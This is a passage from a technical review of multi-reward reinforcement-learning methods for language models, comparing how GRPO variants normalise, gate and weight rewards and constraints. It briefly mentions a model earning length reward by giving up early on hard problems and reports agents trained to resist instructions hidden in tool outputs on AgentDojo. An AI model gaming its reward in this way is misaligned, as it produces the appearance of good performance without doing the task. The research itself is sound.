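| Three | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was that it passed more tests. With three, both methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO did better on length and errors.

Another developer had less success. *What Broke & Why*, Luv Verma's account of training on one or a few GPUs, reports four failed runs that normalised each reward separately, and recommends gating the other rewards on correctness.

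### The weight sweep and the gate

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on the length reward in the mathematics task, using the 7-billion-parameter model. In half the runs, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Each cell gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, followed by the share of answers over the length limit. The untrained model had an average accuracy of 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers were over the limit.

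| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

Without the gate, halving the length weight barely changed either number. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than mathematics. Only a weight of 0.25 made a visible difference.

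With the gate, each cut in the weight led to more long answers. The increases were fairly even under GRPO. Under GDPO, most of the increase came when the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75, so only the direction of the change was predictable.

The gate is easier to control because it fixes the order of the answers. A correct short answer earns both rewards, a correct long one earns only the correctness reward, and a wrong one earns nothing. This order holds for any positive length weight, with or without separate normalisation, so the weight changes only the gaps between them. Without the gate, a short wrong answer can score as high as a long correct one, or higher. With the gate, a group with no correct answers gives no training signal about length, so the model can't earn reward on hard problems by giving up early.

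At a weight of 0.25, the gate raised accuracy by 1.8 points under GRPO and 1.9 under GDPO. Switching from GRPO to GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, added only 0.5 points without the gate and 0.6 with it. Part of the gate's gain probably comes from allowing more long answers, since the share of answers over the length limit was roughly ten times as high with the gate.

### The four answers again

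In the running example, A is slow but faithful, B is fast but makes something up, C is faithful but badly structured, and D passes only the structure check. Three of the four pass on structure, two on faithfulness and one on speed. Separate normalisation, using the standard deviation with divisor $G$, turns these passes and failures into the following values.

| Check | Value of a pass | Value of a failure | Difference |
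|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | +0.58 | −1.73 | 2.31 |
| Faithfulness | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Speed | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |

Answer B gets 0.58 for structure, −1.00 for faithfulness and 1.73 for speed, a total of 1.31. The next table compares the methods, with every weight equal to 1. The gated versions reward structure and speed only when an answer is faithful. GDPO's batch step would rescale the separately normalised columns without changing the order of the answers.

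| Answer | Summed first | Normalised separately | Gated, summed first | Gated, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.51 | +2.73 |
| B | +1.00 | +1.31 | −0.90 | −1.58 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.31 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.58 |

Separate normalisation breaks the tie between A and B in favour of the unfaithful answer, and moves the faithful C below the unfaithful D. This happens because only one answer is fast and only one has broken structure, and normalisation gives a rare pass or failure a larger magnitude than a result from an even split. The two faithful answers now average −0.15 and the two unfaithful ones +0.15, so the update slightly discourages faithfulness even though its weight is as high as the others.

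Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derived the general rule. If the statistics stay fixed during an update, GDPO gives reward $k$ an effective weight of $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$ on prompt $x$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the reward's standard deviation within the group. They note that this matters little for pass-or-fail rewards in groups of four. In the example, a speed weight below 0.87 puts A ahead of B. The effect grows with group size. If only one of 16 answers is fast and half are faithful, the speed weight has to be below 0.48 for A to stay ahead.

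With the gate, A ranks clearly first under either method, which is safer than relying on the rare successes being the important ones. The disadvantage is that speed has no effect in this group, because the only fast answer is unfaithful.

### Rewards that overlap or are nearly satisfied

Normalising each reward separately equalises their spread but doesn't remove the correlations between them. If three rewards all rise when an answer is correct, that shared variation enters the sum three times. Gating, which sets some rewards to zero unless a condition is met, makes this more common. In a tool-calling task with four rewards, Olaleye and colleagues set the format, length and structure rewards to zero unless the answer was accurate. They calculated that correlations between rewards would account for 57% of the variance of an ordinary weighted sum with batch-level normalisation.

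The WAS-PO method multiplies the vector of normalised rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their correlation matrix. This operation, called whitening, makes the components uncorrelated before the weights are applied. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) had already combined normalisation with whitening.

Whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. For two rewards with weights $a > b$, this happens to the second one when their correlation exceeds

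$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the smaller weight negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where accuracy and format had a correlation of about 0.98, the weights on the normalised rewards became 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool calling with three or four rewards, WAS-PO reached a training reward almost 4% higher than GDPO's, but its accuracy on new examples was slightly lower. Whitening is therefore poorly suited to gates, because they create the strong correlations that make it risky.

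In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that a reward close to its maximum keeps its full influence under GDPO as long as it varies within groups. They multiply each weight by $(1 - s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the average reward in the batch as a share of its possible range. With $\gamma = 1$, a format reward averaging 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward averaging 0.40 keeps 60%. The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per configuration.

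An objective with more room for improvement is not necessarily more important, though. If the four-answer group's averages held across the batch, structure would keep 25% of its weight, faithfulness 50% and speed 75%. Before batch normalisation, A would score 0.21 and B 0.94, so B's lead would grow. The discount would also put C back ahead of D, because structure would count for less.

### CorrGRPO

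Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, return to adding the rewards first and change only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms, and each covariance is $\sigma_k \sigma_l \rho_{kl}$, where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between two rewards. A reward on a large scale therefore dominates the denominator. In their example with three rewards, one of them supplies 91% of the total variance although it is only weakly correlated with the other two. CorrGRPO removes the scales and keeps the correlations:

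$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k \left(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven weighted rewards, including valid syntax and running time. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at each of four model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO, compared with 47.6% before training. On the benchmark that matched the training data, this model solved 55 of 228 problems with CorrGRPO and 36 with GRPO.

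They also trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On the AgentDojo test, a 3-billion-parameter model's joint score for usefulness and security was 60.1% with GRPO and 89.6% with CorrGRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with CorrGRPO, at 79.6% compared with 80.3% with GRPO.

CorrGRPO gives equal advantages to answers that GRPO treats as equal. Hu and colleagues show that it multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, which changes the size of the group's contribution to the update but not its direction. In the four-answer example, A and B get +0.43, and C and D get −0.43. A reward on a large scale still dominates the ranking, because the numerator is unchanged.

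If only one reward varies in a group, the correlations in the new denominator sum to 1, so the advantage is the reward's difference from its mean. A small length difference among wrong answers therefore produces only small advantages, much as it does when GRPO leaves out the standard deviation. The main comparisons do not include that simpler variant, so they do not show how much the correlations themselves contribute.

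The formula can also fail badly when rewards conflict. Suppose every correct answer in a group is long and every wrong one is short, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity. The correlation is −1, so the four entries of the correlation matrix add up to zero and the denominator is only $\epsilon$. If half the answers are correct, the numerator is ±0.25 and the advantages are enormous. The published experiments probably avoided this case, because most of the programming rewards rise together and the agent rewards had equal weights. Developers who use CorrGRPO for conflicting rewards should set a minimum value for the denominator.

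### When a coefficient cancels

A small bonus for format or length can produce full-sized advantages in groups where nothing else varies. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this with agents doing household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. Completing a task earned 10 points. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The extra reward was $\lambda$ times the change in that score since the previous step, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The changes largely cancel over an episode, so the extra reward could total at most 0.1 points.

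The bonus looks harmless beside a reward of 10, but early in training every attempt in a group often fails. If $s_i$ is the quantity that the bonus rewards and $\sigma_s$ is its spread, the advantage in such a group is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda \sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend. In all three runs the agent ended with a success rate of 1% or less. In the ALFWorld runs that collapsed, prediction accuracy approached 100% because the agents had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the bonus.

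The software made the amplification worse by normalising over individual steps. Normalising over four complete attempts limits any advantage to 1.5, but if each attempt has 50 steps, normalising over the steps allows an advantage of up to about 14.

The cancellation happens only when the bonus accounts for most of the spread in rewards. If another term varies more, such as a penalty for invalid actions, normalisation amplifies that term instead. Wang's result also covers only one kind of bonus, and some published methods with prediction rewards have succeeded.

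*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation. It analyses a single pass-or-fail reward with success probability $p$, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by this number works like an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. The argument does not cover a group in which every attempt fails and the rewards differ only because of a secondary reward.

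GDPO avoids the cancellation by applying the weights after the division. In the earlier example of four wrong answers that differ only in length, the shortest gets +1.34 under GRPO whatever the length weight. Under GDPO, before the batch step, it gets +1.34 with a weight of 1 and +0.13 with a weight of 0.1. A developer can keep a small bonus small by either using separate normalisation with a small weight or leaving out the standard deviation. The same cancellation distorts the multiplier on a constraint when training adds the cost to the reward before normalising.

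### Noise when a reward hardly varies

Adding rewards before normalising them can produce noise when they cancel each other out. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 1, 0 and 1.02 on another. Their totals are 1, 1, 1 and 1.02. GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58 because of a difference of 0.02. If each reward is normalised separately, the large differences still cancel and no advantage exceeds 0.02 before the batch step. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to use GDPO.

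Normalising each reward separately adds noise when one reward is nearly constant. Suppose a checker gives four answers faithfulness scores of 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98. These differences are probably meaningless, but normalisation turns the scores into −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, as large as the values for a pass/fail check that half the answers fail. If another reward varied by whole points, adding the rewards before normalising would have kept the faithfulness differences negligible.

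The usual safeguard is the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator, but it helps only when the spread is about as small as $\epsilon$. Olaleye and colleagues use 0.0001, which would only reduce the 1.41 in this example to 1.39. A pass mark works better, because all four answers would then receive the same score and the reward would have no effect on the group's advantages.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues measured the problem with a single total reward. Prompts whose rewards barely varied still produced substantial gradients from the task reward, but those gradients carried almost no useful information. They therefore ranked prompts by reward variance and trained only on the top ones that together made up a chosen share of the batch's total variance. This improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution.

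A developer who normalises several rewards separately should check the spread of each one and ignore a reward in any group where its spread is smaller than the scorer's usual error. Checking only the variance of the total reward is not enough, because a group's structure scores can vary widely while its faithfulness scores are almost identical. Such a group would pass the filter, and separate normalisation would still amplify the noise in the faithfulness scores.

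## Constraints with learned multipliers in GRPO, from 2026

Summing the reward and costs before normalising them can also distort the effect of a constraint's multiplier. Raising the multiplier may have no effect in some groups and too large an effect in others. In February 2026, Girgis and colleagues analysed this problem and proposed Constrained GRPO, which normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers.

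### Limits as allowed rates

Constrained GRPO gives an answer a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so each limit is the largest share of answers allowed to break that rule. A developer can also turn a goal into a constraint. To require at least 95% correct answers, the developer gives each wrong answer a cost of 1 and sets the limit at 0.05.

The weight on the reward, $\lambda_R$, and the multipliers always add up to one. Training keeps an unrestricted number $z$ for each of them and computes

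$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_R = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

With a reward and two constraints, each weight is one third if every $z$ is zero. If $z$ for the first constraint rises to 2, its weight becomes 0.79 and the other two weights each fall to 0.11. A badly violated constraint can therefore dominate the update without making it larger. Stooke and colleagues achieved a similar effect in robotics by dividing by $1+\lambda$.

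The drawback is that a limit the model cannot meet gradually takes nearly all the weight. Girgis and colleagues warn that one such limit can stall progress on everything else, so they set lower correctness limits for smaller models.

### Why the order matters

The simplest way to add constraints to GRPO is to compute a combined score $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$ for each answer and normalise that. This gives the normalised cost of constraint $k$ an effective weight of

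$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\, \frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_{C_k}$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the cost and of the combined score within the group. The same formula holds for the reward. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them changes the effective weight of every term.

Suppose training rewards brevity and sets limits on bad format and wrong answers. In one group of eight answers, the brevity scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, one answer has bad format and half are wrong. A second group is the same except that every answer is right. The table shows the effect of raising the multiplier on correctness from 0.2 to 0.6, assuming the terms are uncorrelated.

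| Term | Multiplier | Effective weight, half the answers wrong | Effective weight, all answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Format | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.49 → 0.11 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| Correctness | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0 → 0 |

In the first group, halving the multiplier on brevity cuts its effective weight by more than three quarters. In the second group, halving the multiplier has no effect, because $\sigma_S$ halves as well. The same happens in any group where correctness does not vary, so the pressure for brevity there stays the same. With separate normalisation, the weight on brevity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in both groups.

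Within a single group, changing one multiplier doesn't alter the balance between the other terms: brevity and format keep the same ratio throughout the table. The balance shifts only when training adds up groups with different standard deviations, so Girgis and colleagues' claim that changing one multiplier alters it is too strong for a single group.

Neither order fully matches the theory of constrained optimisation, in which a multiplier applies the same weight to violations on every prompt. GRPO's division makes that weight depend on the group, so the standard theorems no longer apply, and training may settle on a policy that is not the best one that satisfies the constraints.

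### Lava and driving

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a simple grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each violation rate had a limit of 1%. When they combined the terms first, both rates fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised the terms separately, the rates rose towards their limits, so the agent used the risk it was allowed. Training with separate normalisation also varied less across five runs.

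In a version with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to lava when the terms were combined before normalisation. The formula suggests this happens because the lava cost has an effective weight of 1, whatever its multiplier, when no attempt in a group reaches the goal and only that cost varies.

The second experiment trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan four seconds of driving at a time. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, averages scores for progress, comfort and similar qualities, but gives zero to any plan that causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. One run used this score as the reward. Other runs limited each of the first three violations to 1%. In the table, recovery scenes start the car in a bad position or facing the wrong way. The last three columns cover ordinary scenes.

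| Training | Score, ordinary scenes | Score, recovery scenes | No collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, zero for any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights tried | 0.623 | 0.385 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |
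| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward drove faster, collided more often, and ended with a lower score than the starting model. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a sparse training signal, because any plan with a violation gets zero however well it does otherwise. GRPO's division may have contributed, since when every plan in a group is safe, it turns small differences in progress into advantages as large as those from big differences. But PPO, which does not use groups, scored only 0.589 with the same reward, so the division cannot be the whole explanation.

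PPO-Lagrangian did better than Constrained GRPO on recovery scenes and had fewer collisions in both kinds of scene. But it made less progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as a critic.

When the terms were combined first, the model stayed below the required rate for the drivable area even after that constraint's multiplier had risen close to 1. Progress kept improving although its weight was near zero. This fits the calculation above, because groups in which every plan stays on the road would still train the model for progress at full strength.

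### Brevity with a limit on wrong answers

The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers, proper format and a whole-number result. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
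| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

The largest accuracy gap between Constrained GRPO and GDPO is on the 7-billion-parameter model, but it is hard to interpret because GDPO's answers were half as long. A smaller weight on brevity might have made them longer and more accurate. The evidence is clearer on the smallest model, where Constrained GRPO's accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher and its answers were almost the same length as GDPO's. The comparison leaves out the models before training, so it doesn't show how much accuracy any method gained or lost.

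On the largest model, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO but used 28% more tokens. It did much worse on the two smaller models.

### Learned prices, fixed prices and gates

These experiments changed several things at once, whereas Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the multiplier in *AP-GRPO*. They trained a speech model to reconstruct what people with speech disorders meant to say. The anchors were words that a speech recogniser had recognised with high confidence. The constraint required an average anchor score of at least 0.95, and the method normalised reward and constraint separately.

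On recordings of people with severe speech impairments, the word error rate was 0.493 with a multiplier of zero, 0.470 with a fixed multiplier of 1 and 0.289 with a learned one. The learned multiplier fluctuated around 1, so its average level does not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the multiplier rising when the model dropped anchors and falling afterwards, but they tested only one positive fixed value.

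A simple gate can also compete with learned multipliers. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to finish tasks within a stated budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. They measured each reward's regret, the average gap in percentage points between its rate of success within budget and the best rate any method achieved.

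| Reward | Regret |
|---|---|
| Learned price for going over, plus a penalty for how far | 2.92 |
| Zero for going over | 3.33 |
| −1 for going over | 6.00 |
| Learned price for going over | 7.46 |
| Cut-off at the budget during training | 7.56 |

A gate that gave zero reward whenever the agent went over budget did far better than a learned multiplier alone. This may be because the multiplier falls once the agent mostly complies, so successes over budget earn some reward again, while the gate always gives them zero. The combined method's lead over the gate is small, and each setting had only one training run.

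The gate worked here, whereas the all-or-nothing reward failed in driving. Lamb and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and their tasks either succeeded or failed. An agent that was already succeeding within budget therefore had no secondary score to increase.

### Limiting length, or limiting the loss of accuracy

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) maximise correctness subject to an average length of at most $B$ tokens. They first used a penalty of $(\ell - B)/B$ for an answer of length $\ell$, which still rewards shorter answers below the budget, and lengths collapsed early in training. Because they include the penalty in the reward before normalising, even a small multiplier can have a large effect in groups where only length varies.

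Their solution sets the cost to zero for any answer within the budget, while the multiplier still follows the average length. They also cap the multiplier at $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $B$ is the budget and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, so a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 0.6, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores zero.

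With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, down from 51.1% before training, and used 52% fewer tokens. Ordinary GRPO scored 48.4% and used more tokens. The theoretical bound for the clipped cost is much looser than these results, since it limits the lost reward only to $B/L_{\max}$, which would allow a loss of about 50 points of accuracy here.

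In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (October 2025), Gao, Li and colleagues had reversed the problem with PALU, a method that minimises length subject to a minimum accuracy. Each training question has its own token budget, which starts at 16,000. The budget shrinks if the model got at least 80% of its latest answers to that question right, and otherwise returns to 16,000. This on-off rule replaces the multiplier, which they considered too slow and too sensitive to its step size.

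The main experiment reduced the budget by the difference in length between the longest and median correct answers. If the longest had 9,000 tokens and the median 5,000, a budget of 9,000 would fall to 5,000. About half the correct answers would then be too long, so the model would have to shorten them or the smaller budget would not be kept next time.

With eight answers per question, the test is noisy. A model that solves a question 90% of the time still gets fewer than seven of eight right 19% of the time, which resets the budget. But the rule protects difficult questions, because high accuracy on easy ones cannot make up for failures on hard ones.

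On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length fell from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. The main comparison leaves out ordinary GRPO training on the same data, so part of the accuracy gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. Gao and colleagues do not claim that responses would also be shorter in other subjects.

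### Constraints written in the prompt

A user may also state constraints in the prompt, such as a budget for a trip or a preferred cuisine. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, train models to pay attention to them. Despite its name, constraint-aware reinforcement learning, the method uses no limits or multipliers. It adds a reward for task success to

$$0.001 \times D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\text{without constraints}})\right)$$

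which is larger when removing the constraints from the prompt would change the model's output more. A model that ignores the constraints would score close to zero on this term.

The term does not measure whether the output obeys the constraints. A plan that did the opposite of what the user asked could also score highly on it, so training relies on the task reward to encourage the right changes.

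On TravelPlanner, a travel-planning test, an 8-billion-parameter model produced fully valid plans for 56.1% of 180 requests, compared with 45.0% when trained on task success alone. The trained model satisfied 73.1% of users' individual constraints, but only 59.4% of its plans satisfied all the constraints in the request, so the rate per constraint can be high even when many plans break at least one. The gain on BlocksWorld, where the model plans how to stack blocks, was smaller, from 73.8% to 77.2%.

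### When violations are rare

Constrained GRPO measures violations over the whole batch but learns how to avoid them within groups. Suppose 1% of answers break a rule, and a batch has 512 prompts with eight answers each. It will contain about 41 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.3 points. The chance that a given group contains a violation is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

Only about 40 groups then provide information about which answers to avoid. In the other 472, every cost is zero. If the weight on the reward is 0.1, normalising the reward and cost separately keeps it at 0.1 in those groups. Combining them before normalising raises it to 1, so the model is trained on most of the batch as if there were no constraint.

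The 7.7% figure assumes that every prompt is equally risky. If 2% of prompts produce violations half the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is still 1%, but only about ten groups contain a violation. If 1% of prompts always produce violations and the rest never do, every cost in the violating groups is 1, and no group contains both violations and non-violations. With a limit of 0.5%, the multiplier would keep rising, but the model would learn nothing about those prompts. Because the weights add up to one, the rising multiplier would also reduce the weight on the other goals.

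Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect in speech reconstruction. Training on the anchor reward alone only lowered the word error rate from 0.750 to 0.747. They explain that anchors are easy to recognise, so the candidates' scores were nearly the same and gave almost no signal.

Small batches also make the multiplier noisy. The grid experiment collected 64 episodes per update. If 1% of episodes violate the constraint, 53% of batches contain no violation, and a single violation gives a measured rate of 1.6%. The multiplier therefore moves up or down largely by chance, and only its average over many updates is informative.

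Larger groups are more likely to contain a violation, and the chance is 47% for a group of 64. But if the total number of answers stays the same, the batch still contains only about 41 violations. Sampling more of the prompts that provoke violations gives the model more violations to learn from. The violation rate in training then no longer matches the rate in ordinary use, which the developer has to measure separately.

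### What a limit guarantees

Girgis and colleagues call the all-or-nothing driving reward a hard constraint and the learned limits soft constraints, but the model can still violate either kind. A learned multiplier can make a limit hold on average over the training prompts, if the model is able to meet the limit and training succeeds.

A model that meets a limit on average in training may not meet it on new prompts. On GSM8K, the three models met their correctness limits of 75%, 90% and 95% on the training problems. On the test problems they reached 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7%. Girgis and colleagues describe this as a small shift, but the two larger models made about twice as many mistakes as their limits allowed. Similarly, the model that Liu and colleagues trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 2,462 tokens on the test benchmarks, ranging from 1,556 on MATH to 3,976 on the harder AIME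 problems.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of prompt. Suppose half the requests allow an agent 10 steps and half allow 30, and the limit lets the agent exceed its budget on 10% of all requests. An agent that exceeds the budget on 20% of the 10-step requests and none of the 30-step requests meets the limit. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by learning a separate multiplier for each training budget. However, no reward they tested produced perfect compliance. Separate limits also leave fewer violations for learning each multiplier.

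A developer who needs a rule to hold in every answer has to enforce it during generation, or check each answer and reject those that break it. If the rule only needs to hold on average, the developer still has to measure the violation rate on new prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1% takes 299 independent answers with no violations.

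## When one objective falls as others rise, and weights that adapt

A learned multiplier gives an objective more weight when training breaks a limit. Other methods set no limit and adjust the weights according to how each objective is progressing. These methods are meant to keep an easy objective from dominating the updates, and some are also meant to reach trade-offs that fixed weights miss. There is little evidence that they reach such trade-offs. A 2026 comparison of nine methods found that, on some models, accuracy fell with nearly all of them while answers became shorter and clearer.

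### Two ways to adapt the weights

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two methods in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They tested the methods mainly on Qwen3-8B, with rewards for correct, concise and clear answers to mathematics problems.

The first method keeps the developer's weights and trains harder after a checkpoint that extends the Pareto front. It measures the *hypervolume*, the volume of the region that the best checkpoints so far dominate. With two objectives, a checkpoint scoring (0.8, 0.5) covers an area of 0.4, and a second one at (0.6, 0.7) adds 0.12. The method multiplies every reward in the next batch by

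$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta H)$$

where $\Delta H$ is the added volume. The factor is 0.68 in this example and 0.5 after a checkpoint that adds nothing.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor should have no effect under GRPO, because normalisation cancels it. Yet in the three GRPO comparisons, average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.8 points, and average length by up to 82 tokens. Differences of that size are therefore probably chance variation between runs.

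The second method does change the balance. It updates each weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\, I_i\right), \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

and rescales the weights to add up to one. Here $\eta$ and $\mu$ set the speed of the change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. Suppose two objectives have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and 0.2, so that $I$ is 1 and 0.04. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, equal weights become 0.524 and 0.476. In training, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which was harder to learn.

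The table compares this method with equal fixed weights. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints on the Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Fixed: accuracy, tokens, clarity | Adaptive: accuracy, tokens, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0%, 861, 96.0% | 83.6%, 650, 98.0% |
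| REINFORCE | 76.0%, 1,336, 85.0% | 80.2%, 1,202, 86.8% |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 847, 93.7% | 82.0%, 701, 98.0% |

The adaptive weights look clearly better in these runs, which used a decaying learning rate and no clipping. But in the hypervolume experiment, which kept the learning rate constant, GRPO with fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity reached 83.7%, 650 tokens and 97.0%, almost exactly the adaptive result. With REINFORCE, equal fixed weights reached 79.8% with only 872 tokens. So the training settings mattered at least as much as the weights. In further tests where both sides used the same constant learning rate, Lu and colleagues still found better trade-offs with adaptive weights.

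### The claim about fixed weights

Lu and colleagues motivate their work by claiming that fixed weights provably miss the parts of a Pareto front that curve inward. But a Pareto front of average rewards has no such parts when all randomised policies are allowed, as the theory of weighted sums established. The claim therefore holds only if the network cannot represent the necessary mixtures of policies, or if training cannot find them.

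Lu and colleagues argue that average rewards are non-convex functions of the model's parameters. This does not imply that the front curves inward. If a model gives a careful answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a hasty one otherwise, both average scores are curved functions of $\theta$, yet the front between them is a straight line. Their experiments do not establish that the front curves inward either.

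The gradient rule is derived by finding the weights that would most improve the plain sum of all the objectives after the next update. It is therefore better understood as another way to maximise an equally weighted sum than as a way to find points that a weighted sum would miss. It may be slightly faster, since the checkpoints on the front appeared about six steps earlier on average, out of about 70.

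Lu and colleagues also report that the gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On both models, accuracy fell whenever answers became shorter.

### Shifting weight away from learned objectives

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, avoid the cost of separate gradients by using only the average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward over the batch. The weight is each reward's share of the total coefficient of variation:

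$$w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 0.33 at a pass rate of 90% and 1 at 50%, so two rewards with these pass rates would get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The idea is that once nearly every answer earns a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. In a tool-calling run with ordinary GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward rose quickly only after that.

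SAW can weight either the rewards before GRPO adds them or the advantages that GDPO normalises separately. The table compares it with equal weights and with the gradient rule of Lu and colleagues. Tool-calling results are accuracies, and summaries are scored out of 20.

| Task and model size | Base method | Equal weights | Gradient rule | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
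| Tool calling, 1.5B | GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3B | GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
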